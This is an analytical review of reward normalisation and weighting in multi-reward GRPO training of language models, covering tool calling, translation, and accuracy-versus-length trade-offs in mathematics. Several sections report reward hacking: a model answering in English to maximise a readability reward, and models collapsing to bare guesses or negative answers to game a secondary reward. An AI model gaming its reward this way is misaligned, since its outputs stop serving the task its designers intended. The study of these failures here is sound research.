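Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to use software tools by writing calls to them, such as a request to a weather service for a given city and date. They took the training problems and both rewards from *ToolRL* (2025). The format reward is 1 if the answer contains all the required parts in the right order, and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward ranges from −3 to 3 and gives partial credit:

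correctness reward = 6 × (points for matches / maximum points) − 3

An answer gets points for the right tool, the right argument names and the right argument values. If the correct call has one tool and two arguments, the maximum is 4 points. A model that gets everything right except one argument value, such as a date, scores 3 of 4, for a reward of 1.5.

One answer can earn the maximum reward for both format and correctness, so the model doesn't have to trade one for the other. But a perfect call earns 6 points more than a completely wrong one, while correct format adds only 1.

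Liu and colleagues trained on 4,000 problems for 100 steps, with four rollouts per problem and five runs of each method. They then tested the models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool calls:

| Training | Correct format | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 4.74% | 17.88% |
| GRPO | 76.33% | 30.18% |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 0% | 29.26% |
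| GDPO | 80.66% | 32.81% |

Without the division, the model learned to call tools almost as accurately, but it lost what little correct formatting it had at the start.

Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately. It applies GRPO's formula once to a group's format rewards and once to its correctness rewards, then adds the two results. It then normalises these sums across the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Some runs without this last step failed to converge. A designer who wants unequal weights has to apply them after the separate normalisation, which would otherwise cancel them.

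On a model with 3 billion parameters, GDPO's lead over GRPO was smaller: 82.23% against 81.64% for format, and 40.87% against 39.20% for accuracy.

### What normalising the sum hides

Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO discards useful differences when it normalises the sum of the rewards. Suppose there are two pass-or-fail rewards and two rollouts per prompt. If one rollout earns neither reward and the other earns one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. It gives the same advantages if the second rollout earns both rewards, whereas GDPO gives −1.41 and 1.41 before the batch step.

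Removing the division also separates these two cases, with advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. In larger groups, removing it still produces slightly more distinct sets of advantages than ordinary GRPO. But the format rate fell to 0% without the division, so the number of distinct sets can't fully explain the results.

Normalising each reward separately can also hide differences between rollouts. Suppose that two of three rollouts earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. At equal weights, GDPO's advantages for the two rewards are exact opposites, so they add up to zero for every rollout. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO gives these rollouts non-zero advantages, which is true for each reward separately but not for this sum.

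### How variation sets a reward's influence

A more general account of the scale problem comes from Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*. They calculate the correlation between each reward and the final advantage. A correlation near 1 means that the reward almost completely determines which rollouts training favours, and a correlation near 0 means that it has almost no say. For very large groups, the correlation for reward i is

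(σ_i² + X_i) / (σ × σ_i)

where σ_i is the standard deviation of reward i, σ is that of the total, and X_i is the sum of the covariances between reward i and the other rewards. If the rewards are independent, X_i is zero. Multiplying reward i by a weight w_i multiplies its standard deviation by the same number, so the correlation becomes

w_i σ_i / √(w_1² σ_1² + w_2² σ_2² + …)

A reward's influence is thus proportional to its weight times its standard deviation. For a pass-or-fail reward of 1, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), or 0.0995 at a success rate of 1% and 0.5 at 50%. With equal weights, the correlations are

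0.0995 / √(0.0995² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.20 for the hard reward

0.5 / √(0.0995² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.98 for the easy reward

A weight of about 5 on the hard reward makes both correlations 0.71. The same calculation gives these values for other success rates, with the easy reward always at 50%:

| Hard reward's success rate | Its correlation at equal weights | Weight that equalises the two | Groups of 16 without a success |
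|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51 | 1.7 | 19% |
| 1% | 0.20 | 5.0 | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.06 | 16 | 98% |
| One in a million | 0.002 | 500 | 99.998% |

As the last column shows, no weight helps in a group where no rollout earns the hard reward. If one rollout in 16 earns it, the reward's standard deviation is 0.24, and a weight of 5 raises that to 1.2, more than twice the easy reward's. At a success rate of 1%, the fivefold weight therefore makes the hard reward dominate in about 15% of the groups and has no effect in the other 85%.

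Ichihara and colleagues tested their analysis on a choice among 50 actions. Each action had its own average value, and each of three rewards was this value plus random noise. The noise had a standard deviation of 10 in the first reward, 1 in the second and 0.1 in the third. The second reward also had a tenth of the first subtracted from it. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, with or without the division. MO-GRPO, which normalises each reward separately as GDPO does but without the batch step, learned all three.

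With these reward definitions, the same action is best on average for all three rewards, so the slow learning did not reflect a trade-off among them. The first reward varied most because it was the least reliable guide to an action's value, so high variance need not mean a strong learning signal.

### Clipping and rescaling in Atari games

Designers of Atari agents had faced the scale problem earlier, because some games award single points and others award thousands. Early deep reinforcement learning agents used reward clipping, which turned every positive reward into 1 and every negative reward into −1. Clipping let researchers train on many games with the same settings, but it changed the agent's objective. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, for example, a pellet worth 10 points counted as much as a ghost worth 200 or more.

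PopArt, which van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues introduced in 2016, made clipping unnecessary. It keeps a running estimate of the mean and spread of the future rewards the agent is learning to predict, and uses this estimate to normalise them. Whenever the estimate changes, PopArt adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in game points stay the same. A ghost remains worth at least 20 times as much as a pellet, because one scale applies to the whole game. Normalising each type of reward separately, as GDPO does, would not preserve that ratio.

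### Scale and the missing format

Liu and colleagues attribute the failure without division to unstable training and don't mention the difference in range between the two rewards. That difference alone can't explain the failure, because ordinary GRPO, which does divide, learned the format from the same rewards. The division also doesn't change the balance between the rewards within a group, since it divides both by the same number. Ichihara and colleagues prove that the correlations are the same without the division.

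The division does change how much one group counts relative to another. Take a group of four in which two tool calls are perfect and two are completely wrong, and all four answers have the same format. In a second group, the calls are equally good, but only one answer has the correct format. The advantages of the successful answers are:

| | Perfect call, first group | Correct format, second group |
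|---|---|---|
| With division | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| Without division | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| Without division, correctness rescaled to 0–1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Without the division, a correct format gets a quarter of the advantage that a perfect call gets. If correctness were scored from 0 to 1, a correct format would get a larger advantage than a perfect call, even without the division. The format reward was therefore probably at a disadvantage because correctness had a larger range and the training did not correct for this between groups.

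The order of learning fits this explanation. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on the same rewards with ordinary GRPO. The correctness reward rose quickly and levelled off around steps 25 to 30. The format reward stayed near zero during this rise and improved only afterwards. By then, the answers in a group probably differed little in correctness, so the standard deviation of the total reward was small, and dividing by it enlarged the remaining differences in format. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes the division as an adaptive step size, which is larger for prompts whose rewards vary less. Without the division, the model may simply have needed more than 100 steps to learn the format.

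The model learned correct tool calls before a fixed format, even though the format looks like the easier task. The starting model got the format right in under 5% of test answers. If the rate was similar in training, about 82% of groups of four contained no correct format, so the format reward could not distinguish between the answers in those groups. The correctness reward gives partial credit, so it could distinguish between answers in many more groups.

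The larger scale of the correctness reward would have added to this disadvantage. At a success rate of 4.74%, the format reward has a standard deviation of 0.21. If the correctness reward has a standard deviation of 2 and the two rewards are independent, the format reward's correlation with the advantage is only 0.11. Rescaling the correctness reward to a range of 0 to 1 would raise this correlation to 0.54.

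Scale is therefore probably part of the explanation, but Liu and colleagues didn't test it directly. That would have required a run without the division in which both rewards had the same range, and a longer run to see whether the model was only slow to learn the format. Neither slow learning nor a small range explains why the format rate fell from 4.74% to 0%. Updates that improved tool calls may have made the correct format less likely, as in the two-task example.

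### A translation reward that favoured the wrong language

In another experiment by Ichihara and colleagues, the sum of the rewards itself favoured the unwanted behaviour. They trained three language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward, BLEURT, measured translation accuracy, and the other, jReadability, measured readability. The readability reward varied more between rollouts than the accuracy reward.

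With GRPO, readability rose and accuracy fell in all three models. Llama-3.2-3B even learned to answer in English. One of its English answers scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy, a total of 1.56. This was higher than the total of 1.09 for a Japanese translation from MO-GRPO, which scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 for accuracy.

The average scores show the same pattern:

| Model | GRPO: accuracy + readability | MO-GRPO: accuracy + readability |
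|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | 0.62 + 0.86 = 1.48 | 0.69 + 0.76 = 1.45 |
| Qwen | 0.65 + 0.74 = 1.39 | 0.67 + 0.67 = 1.34 |
| Llama | 0.60 + 0.90 = 1.50 | 0.66 + 0.69 = 1.35 |

GRPO reached a higher total reward than MO-GRPO every time, so it learned the better policy under the stated objective. MO-GRPO produced better translations because it changed that objective, in effect giving readability a smaller weight. When GPT-4o-mini judged accuracy and readability together, it rated MO-GRPO's translations above those of the starting Llama model 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for GRPO's.

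Correcting the reward also worked. In English-to-Chinese translation, Llama gave 14.7% of its answers in a language other than Chinese before training, 68.7% after training with GRPO, and 5.6% after training with MO-GRPO. Adding a large penalty for such answers reduced the rate to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO.

Normalising within each group wasn't essential either. Ichihara and colleagues measured the mean and standard deviation of each reward on older translation data, then kept these values fixed throughout training. This prevented the problem in Japanese almost as well as MO-GRPO did. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising each group, but warn that fixed values may not suit other data. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) also scales rewards to keep those with large ranges from masking smaller ones. It uses fixed values because the current policy's statistics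 change rapidly early in training.

### Rare successes and noise

Normalising each reward separately gives rare successes a large advantage. If k of G rollouts earn a pass-or-fail reward, each success gets an advantage of √((G − k)/k) for that reward. With one success in 16 rollouts, the success gets about 3.9 and each failure gets −0.26. With eight successes in 16, each success gets 1 and each failure gets −1.

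Suppose that in a group of 16 rollouts, one earns only a hard reward, eight earn only an easy one, and seven earn nothing. GRPO gives the hard success and the easy successes the same advantage, 0.88, because each has a total reward of 1. Normalising each reward separately gives the hard success 3.87 − 1 = 2.87 and each easy success 1 − 0.26 = 0.74. This has much the same effect as giving the hard reward a larger weight, but doesn't require knowing the success rates beforehand.

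But the same rule also enlarges meaningless differences. If the model has almost mastered a reward and 15 of 16 rollouts earn it, the one failure gets −3.9. Training then reacts as strongly to an occasional slip as to a rare success.

The problem is worse for scores with small random variations. Suppose that four answers score 0.90, 1.00, 0.95 and 0.95 on a quality the model has almost mastered, and the differences are only noise. Separate normalisation turns the first two scores into −1.41 and 1.41. If only the first answer succeeds on a second, harder reward, it gets 1.73 for that reward and the others get −0.58. The total is 0.32 for the first answer and 0.83 for the second, so training favours the second answer because of noise. He et al. use an example of this kind to show that separate normalisation can reverse the ranking of two answers.

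Adding the rewards first avoids this reversal only if the harder reward is large enough. In another of their examples, one answer improves slightly on a hard quality and happens to score slightly lower on an almost mastered one. The two differences cancel, so GRPO gives the answer an advantage of zero.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related limit for GRPO with a single reward. Because GRPO divides by the rewards' standard deviation, the mean squared error of a prompt's estimated gradient has a lower bound inversely proportional to the reward variance. If the variance falls to a quarter and nothing else changes, this bound becomes four times as large.

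The benefit of separate normalisation has varied. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B kept its peak accuracy with separate normalisation, but its accuracy peaked early and then declined when the trainer added the rewards before normalising them. On tool use, He and colleagues found that GDPO beat GRPO with the 1.5-billion-parameter model but did slightly worse with the 3-billion-parameter model (35.58% accuracy against 36.27%).

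### Weights that change during training

Two methods from 2026 adjust the weights as training proceeds, and they treat rare successes in opposite ways. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, normalise each reward separately and then multiply it by a weight proportional to its standard deviation in the group. The idea is to give more influence to rewards that currently distinguish between rollouts. But the multiplication undoes the separate normalisation. In their own derivation, the advantage becomes

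(weighted total − its group mean) / (w_1 σ_1 + w_2 σ_2 + …)

This is GRPO's formula with a different denominator. Within a group, the balance between the rewards is the same as in GRPO, so the hard reward at 1% still has a correlation of only 0.20. The new denominator changes the size of the update, making it smaller when the rewards favour different rollouts. *CorrGRPO* (2026) also keeps the total and changes only the denominator, to stop rewards with large ranges from dominating it. In one of its examples, a single reward accounts for 91% of the variance of the total.

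Jiang and colleagues avoided the problem of unequal ranges in their tool-use experiment by scaling both rewards to lie between 0 and 1. They used 16 rollouts per prompt and 500 training steps:

| Method | 3-billion model: accuracy, format | 7-billion model: accuracy, format |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.1%, 5.7% | 47.8%, 0% |
| Accuracy reward only | 36.6%, 5.6% | 52.3%, 0% |
| GRPO on the sum | 51.0%, 60.5% | 58.4%, 76.4% |
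| GDPO | 52.7%, 65.9% | 60.1%, 68.1% |
| DVAO | 56.7%, 76.7% | 63.0%, 79.2% |

DVAO did best on both measures. It balances the rewards within a group exactly as GRPO does, so its lead must come from the different update sizes or from chance. Jiang and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so chance can't be ruled out. The model they label GRPO was trained on accuracy alone, so its low format scores don't show that GRPO does poorly when format is rewarded.

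SAW, the method of He and colleagues, instead weights each reward in proportion to its coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, calculated over the whole batch. For a pass-or-fail reward with success rate p, the coefficient is √((1 − p)/p), or about 10 when p is 1%, 1 at 50% and 0.1 at 99%. SAW therefore gives more weight to a reward the model rarely earns than to one it almost always earns, even when their standard deviations are equal.

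The earlier formula shows how much this matters. The table gives a reward's correlation with the advantage when the other reward has a success rate of 50%, assuming independent rewards and very large groups:

| Method | Reward earned 1% of the time | Reward earned 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO or DVAO | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Separate normalisation | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| SAW with GRPO | 0.89 | 0.02 |
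| SAW with GDPO | 0.99 | 0.10 |

When He and colleagues added SAW to GRPO in the tool-use task, the format reward rose sharply after correctness had levelled off, and it reached its own plateau earlier than it did without SAW. The final gains in accuracy were small. SAW raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 32.55% to 33.53% with GRPO and from 33.82% to 34.02% with GDPO. These figures are averages over four rounds of testing, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. SAW added less than 3% to the training time, whereas a method that compares the gradients of the rewards more than doubled it.

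The coefficient of variation also depends on where a reward's zero lies. If a reward has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, adding 1 to every score lowers the coefficient from 1 to 0.33, although the differences between rollouts stay the same. SAW must shift the correctness reward in this way because it can be negative, so SAW's weights depend partly on an arbitrary offset.

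## Accuracy and answer length in mathematics training

In the tool-use experiment, one answer could earn both rewards in full. Accuracy and brevity are harder to combine, because language models often solve more problems when they reason at greater length. Liu and colleagues rewarded models for both and varied the weight of the length reward. This is one of the most direct tests of whether a smaller weight on an easy reward gives priority to a harder one.

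### Rewarding answers under 4,000 tokens

Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 40,000 competition-level problems. Each run lasted 500 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem. A correct answer earned 1 point, and a response of up to 4,000 tokens earned another point, correct or not. The researchers cut responses off at 8,000 tokens during training but allowed up to 32,000 in the later tests.

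The models first learned to shorten their answers. With DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, the length reward came close to its maximum within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, which normalises each reward separately. Accuracy fell during this period and then recovered, with a larger recovery under GDPO. Under GRPO, accuracy began to fall again after about 400 steps.

Length probably improved faster than accuracy because a model can earn the length reward just by stopping sooner, whereas solving more problems takes new skill. A shortage of correct answers does not explain the difference. Before training, the 1.5B model solved 44% of the problems in Olympiad Bench, one of the test sets, and kept 30% of its responses within 4,000 tokens, so the variance p(1 − p) was 0.25 for accuracy and 0.21 for length. These averages overstate the variance on single problems, since the model may always solve some and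 never solve others.

### Lower weights and a conditional reward

Liu and colleagues then kept the weight of correctness at 1 and lowered the weight of length to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, using DeepSeek-R1-7B. They repeated all four settings with a conditional reward, which pays for a short response only if the answer is also correct. The table shows accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), followed by the share of responses over 4,000 tokens:

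| Length weight | GRPO, added reward | GDPO, added reward | GRPO, conditional | GDPO, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% | 53.3%, 29.2% | 57.7%, 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2%, 2.5% | 54.4%, 1.5% | 55.5%, 38.3% | 56.0%, 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1%, 2.3% | 53.8%, 0.8% | 56.5%, 43.8% | 57.7%, 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3%, 4.9% | 54.7%, 3.9% | 56.8%, 51.2% | 57.7%, 32.8% |

The starting model solved 55.4% of the problems and exceeded 4,000 tokens in 85.6% of its responses.

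With the added reward, halving the length weight barely changed how often responses ran over the limit. Only a weight of 0.25 produced a clear increase, and even then over 95% of responses stayed within the limit. GRPO's accuracy rose by 3.1 points between the highest and lowest weights. The test has 30 problems with 16 responses each, so this is about 15 more correct answers out of 480.

The conditional reward had a much larger effect. At a weight of 1, it raised accuracy by 3.1 points with GRPO and 4.6 points with GDPO, while many more responses exceeded 4,000 tokens. It also greatly reduced the early drop in accuracy during training.

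Liu and colleagues attribute the results to one reward being much easier than the other. They argue that a model often maximises the easier reward unless the weights differ enough to make up for the difference in difficulty. The conditional reward prevents this by making the easy reward depend on the hard one. They add that the weight then has a more predictable effect. The GRPO results support this, but with GDPO nearly all the change in length came between weights of 1 and 0.75.

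Lowering the weight could also work as well as adding the condition. On AIME, GRPO reached 53.3% accuracy both with an added reward at weight 0.25 and with a conditional reward at weight 1, but far fewer responses were too long with the added reward. Average accuracy over all five test sets was also slightly higher with the added reward (68.8% against 68.3%).

### What the two rewards favour

Liu and colleagues do not calculate which answer length their rewards favour. A simple payoff table, which is not part of their analysis, suggests another explanation for why the weight mattered so little. With a length weight of w, the possible outcomes earn:

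| Response | Added reward | Conditional reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 1 + w | 1 + w |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | w | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that on some problem a short response is correct with probability s and a long one with probability l. Under the added reward, a short response earns s + w on average and a long one earns l, so short is better if

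w > l − s

Under the conditional reward, a short response earns s(1 + w), so short is better if

w > l/s − 1

Three invented problems show how far apart these thresholds can be:

| Success rate: long, short | Threshold, added reward | Threshold, conditional reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.20, 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.60, 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.00 |

The first problem resembles the AIME results. The starting model solved 55.4% with mostly long responses, and GRPO at weight 1 solved 50.2% with almost all short responses. If long responses raise accuracy by about five percentage points on a typical problem, shortening is the best policy at all four weights that Liu and colleagues tested. Halving the weight should then change very little, even if the model learns both rewards equally fast.

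A weight of 0.25 favours long responses only on problems where they raise the success rate by more than 25 percentage points, as in the third row. Some AIME problems may be like this, which would explain the small increase in long responses at that weight.

Under the conditional reward, whether a long response is worthwhile depends on the ratio of the success rates of long and short responses, not the difference. At weight 1, a long response must more than double the chance of success, and at weight 0.25 it must multiply it by more than 1.25. Doubling is more likely on hard problems, where short responses rarely succeed. Consistent with this, GRPO at weight 1 exceeded the limit in 29.2% of responses on AIME but only 2.7% on MATH, an easier test set.

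These thresholds are for expected reward, and normalisation can shift the weights at which GRPO and GDPO switch.

The published scores also make it possible to compare the models' total rewards. The next table adds average accuracy on the five test sets to the length weight times the share of responses within the limit. The middle two columns use models trained on the added reward at the weight shown. The last uses the GDPO model trained on the conditional reward at weight 1, but scores it with the added reward:

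| Length weight | Starting model | GRPO, added | GDPO, added | GDPO, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.138 | 1.674 | 1.686 | 1.655 |
| 0.75 | 1.024 | 1.421 | 1.433 | 1.417 |
| 0.5 | 0.909 | 1.183 | 1.184 | 1.180 |
| 0.25 | 0.795 | 0.933 | 0.939 | 0.942 |

At weights of 0.5 and above, the models trained on the added reward earned more of it than the conditional model did, although the conditional model was more accurate. Their lower accuracy is therefore not evidence that they failed to learn the best policy for that reward. At a weight of 0.25, the conditional model earned slightly more of the added reward, which would suggest a small failure of learning if the difference is real. The difference may be due to chance, since Liu and colleagues report no repeated training runs for these settings.

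The experiment does establish that halving the length weight made little difference to this model, and that changing which responses earned the length reward made a large one. It does not show that length dominated because it was easier to learn. Several controls would help to separate the explanations:

- A run with a length weight of zero would show how much the 8,000-token cutoff shortens responses by itself. Longer responses lose their final answer, so even a reward for accuracy alone discourages them.
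- Weights between 0.01 and 0.1 would cover the range in which the payoff table predicts a change on problems like the first two.
- Training could start from two versions of the model, one that usually writes short responses and one that usually writes long ones. If both ended with similar lengths at the same weight, the objective would be the likely cause. If they ended far apart, the starting policy would matter too.
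- A different reward, just as quick to learn but fully compatible with accuracy, would show whether an easy reward delays a hard one when there is no trade-off.

### When GRPO cancels a small weight

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, ran a similar experiment that included training on correctness alone. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on hard mathematics problems, with a limit of 512 tokens, and rewarded responses under 200 tokens. The table gives the share of test problems that a model solved at least once in four attempts, and its average response length in tokens:

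| Training reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 14.0%, 479 | 7.6%, 497 |
| Correctness only | 48.1%, 328 | 63.4%, 310 |
| Correctness and brevity, equal weights | 13.8%, 9 | 22.0%, 9 |
| Correctness 0.9, brevity 0.1 | 20.2%, 40 | 21.3%, 9 |
| Brevity only if correct | 45.3%, 220 | 58.1%, 175 |

With equal weights, both models stopped reasoning and wrote a bare guess of about nine tokens. The objective probably favoured guessing. The smaller model's guesses were correct about 12% of the time and always under 200 tokens, for an average reward of (0.12 + 1)/2 = 0.56. The model trained on correctness alone was correct 31% of the time, so it would have needed to keep about 81% of its responses under 200 tokens to match that reward, but its responses averaged 328 tokens.

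At weights of 0.9 and 0.1, however, reasoning would have earned a higher reward. The smaller model gave short, correct answers about 15% of the time, and nearly all its responses were short, so its average reward was about 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.24. The model trained on correctness alone would have averaged at least 0.9 × 0.31 = 0.28 under the same weights. Training on the weighted reward therefore led to a lower weighted reward than training on correctness alone.

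Li and colleagues showed this more clearly in a second test, which replaced the brevity reward with a reward for negative final answers. Only about 5% of the problems have negative answers. At every weight tested from 0.1 to 0.5, Qwen3-1.7B eventually gave negative answers almost every time and was correct only 2% to 3% of the time. Lower weights only delayed this. At a weight of 0.1, a policy that almost always gives negative answers earns about 0.13, less than half of the 0.28 that the correctness-only model would earn. By the same calculation, the correctness-only model would earn more at any weight below about 0.22. The larger model avoided the collapse at 0.1, solving 61.6% of problems within four attempts.

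Li and colleagues attribute the problem to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If no answer in a group is correct, only the second reward varies, so the division cancels its weight, however small. At a success rate of 5%, about 66% of groups of eight contain no correct answer, so the second reward has its full effect in most groups.

The conditional reward avoids this because every answer in such a group gets zero reward. GDPO applies the weights after normalising each reward, so the cancellation cannot be the main reason the weight had so little effect on it in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

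To separate the effects of the objective, the normalisation and the starting policy, Li and colleagues calculated the average GRPO update in a small model of the problem. The policy can make a serious attempt, which earns 1 if it succeeds, or take a shortcut that always earns w. It can also do neither, which earns nothing. The table gives the largest w at which training still settles on serious attempts, with groups of eight:

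| Success rate of a serious attempt | Exact policy gradient | GRPO, 85% serious attempts at the start | GRPO, 10% serious attempts at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | None found down to 0.001 |

The exact gradient switches to the shortcut where the two expected rewards are equal, so its column gives the optimal switching point under the objective. GRPO switches at a larger shortcut reward than this when serious attempts usually succeed, and at a smaller one when they usually fail. The starting policy affects the result only on the harder problems. At a success rate of 0.3, a shortcut worth 0.1 has a lower expected reward than a serious attempt, but GRPO still converges to the shortcut if the policy starts with few serious attempts.

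Li and colleagues also prove that, with equal weights, the average GRPO update leads to the shortcut from any starting policy. This theorem is less informative about learnability because the shortcut has the higher expected reward in every case it covers.

### Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

Li and colleagues' proposed remedy gives 1 point for a correct short answer, half a point for a correct long answer and nothing for a wrong one. After GRPO's normalisation, this reward is the same as the conditional reward that Liu and colleagues used at weight 1. It kept most of the accuracy of correctness-only training while shortening responses by 33% and 44%. It also worked for programming, where the second reward was for fast programs. Qwen3-4B solved 59.5% of the test problems within four attempts with the conditional reward, 35.0% with the simple sum, and 59.3% when trained on correctness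 alone.

A designer still has to decide which reward should depend on the other. Li and colleagues suggest training briefly on each reward alone and giving priority to the one that changes the model least. This method selected correctness in all their settings, though they note that a reward that changes the model little may still not match what the designer wants.

An earlier comparison also favoured giving the length reward only to correct answers. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model partly on shortened versions of its own responses. With this restriction, the model averaged 63.3% accuracy on five mathematics tests and used 2,710 tokens per response. When wrong answers could also earn the length reward, accuracy was 60.2% and responses averaged 4,658 tokens, nearly the same length as before training.

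Rewarding short wrong answers therefore left the responses of Han and colleagues' model long, whereas it reduced those of Li and colleagues' models to bare guesses. This is possibly because Han and colleagues' model solved 58.9% of the test problems before training, so it would have produced fewer groups without a correct answer. In such groups, the rewards differ only by response length.

Han and colleagues also varied the weights while keeping the condition:

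| Length weight | Accuracy weight | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 62.4% | 3,974 |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 62.4% | 4,547 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 61.8% | 3,243 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 63.3% | 2,710 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 60.3% | 4,482 |

Changing the weights had a large but inconsistent effect. Raising the length weight from 0.9 to 1.5, with the accuracy weight at 1.0, made responses longer. Han and colleagues suggest that the accuracy reward still dominated in that run because it is either 0 or 1, while the length reward varies over a smaller range. This does not explain why responses were longer than with no length reward. Differences between training runs may be part of the reason.

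Such differences can be large. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B twice with a brevity bonus for correct answers only. The starting model scored 88.8% on a mathematics test, with an average of 5,553 tokens per answer. After 1,200 steps, one run scored 84.4% with 2,255 tokens, and the other scored 59.6% with 591.

Lee and colleagues also tried three settings in which length affected the reward for wrong answers as well as correct ones. All three runs collapsed, even at a weight of 0.01. They conclude that any continuous length term on wrong answers makes training prone to collapse. This is plausible because small weights cancel out, but three failures out of three are weak evidence when one of the two runs without the term also failed. Their printed formula would also penalise short wrong answers most, while their explanation depends on long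 ones being penalised most. They describe advantages that grow without limit, but GRPO's normalisation keeps every advantage in a group of 16 below about 3.9.

Their own method gives the bonus only for correct answers and reduces its weight when accuracy drops. Other designs also reduce the pressure for short answers when accuracy is low. According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Short-RL turns off its length penalty if accuracy in a batch falls, and ASRR applies one only after the model reaches a target accuracy. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) multiplies its length reward by 1 − e^(−αδ), where δ is the number of correct answers in the group and α is a constant. If α is 0.1, this factor is about 0.10 with one correct answer and 0.80 with 16, so the length reward has more weight on easy problems.

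*GRPO-LEAD* (2025) instead lowers the score for wrong answers from 0 to −1. It reports that turning off the length reward did not fully stop a decline in accuracy, which is another reason to include a correctness-only run in such experiments. In the payoff table, a score of −1 doubles the thresholds for the conditional reward. On the problem with success rates of 0.20 and 0.10, the length weight must exceed 2 for short responses to be the better choice.

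Going by the payoff table, training could also reward whichever length works better on each problem. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compares the accuracy of short and long responses to each problem, then penalises length if the short ones are more accurate and rewards it if the long ones are. But the length term also applies to wrong answers and can be as large as the reward for correctness. On a problem that favours long responses, a wrong answer of the maximum length earns 1 point, almost as much as the 1.1 points for a correct answer a tenth as long.

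## Easy and hard problems trained together at equal reward

When a language model trains on correctness alone, every right answer earns the same reward, so reward size cannot explain which problems it learns first. The designer can still choose which problems to include, but the evidence on mixing easy and hard ones conflicts. Easy problems hindered learning on hard ones in one set of experiments, while in another the model could learn the hard ones only with the help of easier ones.

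### When all answers earn nearly the same

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that a prompt contributes almost nothing to the expected gradient if the model's answers to it all earn nearly the same reward. For rewards between −1 and 1,

length of ∇V(x) ≤ 6 × L × γ × s^(2/3)

Here V(x) is the expected reward on prompt x, s is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's answers, L is the length of an answer in tokens, and γ caps how strongly the network's logits respond to its parameters. For a pass-or-fail reward of 1, the last factor is 0.63 at a success rate of 50%, 0.10 at 0.1% and 0.01 at one in a million. The formula gives only an upper limit, and the true gradient can be much smaller. The limit does not depend directly on the average reward, so a model whose answers all earn 0.5 gets as little signal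 as one whose answers all earn nothing.

Language models are usually trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. This enlarges small updates, but it doesn't correct the imbalance between easy and hard prompts, because Adam works on the gradient of the whole batch. If an easy prompt contributes 0.1 to the gradient of one parameter and a hard prompt contributes 0.0001, Adam divides the sum by a single number, so the easy prompt still has a thousand times the influence. A higher learning rate doesn't help either, because it scales both contributions equally. Adam could help with a parameter that only the hard prompt uses, but different prompts share most of a language model's parameters.

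Razin and colleagues also tested whether the trouble came from weak gradients or just a lack of sampled successes. They used classification tasks with few enough labels to calculate the gradient exactly. They first trained a network to spread its probability over several labels for each example. They then gave one label a reward of 1 and all others −1, and for some examples the rewarded label was one the network had not learned to give. Even with exact gradients and Adam, reinforcement learning did not reach a high reward on these examples in a reasonable time, whereas supervised training quickly did. In a simplified linear model, they proved that reinforcement learning needs at least on the order of 1/s² steps to make the right label the most likely one, compared with about ln(1/s) for supervised training. If s is 0.03, these are roughly 1,100 and 3.5 steps, ignoring constant factors.

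They found the same weakness in GPT-2 and T5-base, two small, older language models. In three of seven text-generation datasets, many prompts had a low average reward, and the reward hardly varied between answers. On one of these datasets, which asks questions about stories, ordinary training reached an average training reward of 0.10. Raising the learning rate, sampling answers more randomly and adding an entropy bonus all gave lower rewards, but supervised training beforehand raised the reward to 0.54. With 40% of the usual supervised steps and 1% of the labelled examples, the model still reached 96% of the reward it reached after full supervised training.

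### Competition problems that stop improving

*POPE* examines mathematics problems on which nearly every answer fails. It measures progress by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent answers is correct. For a single problem with success rate p,

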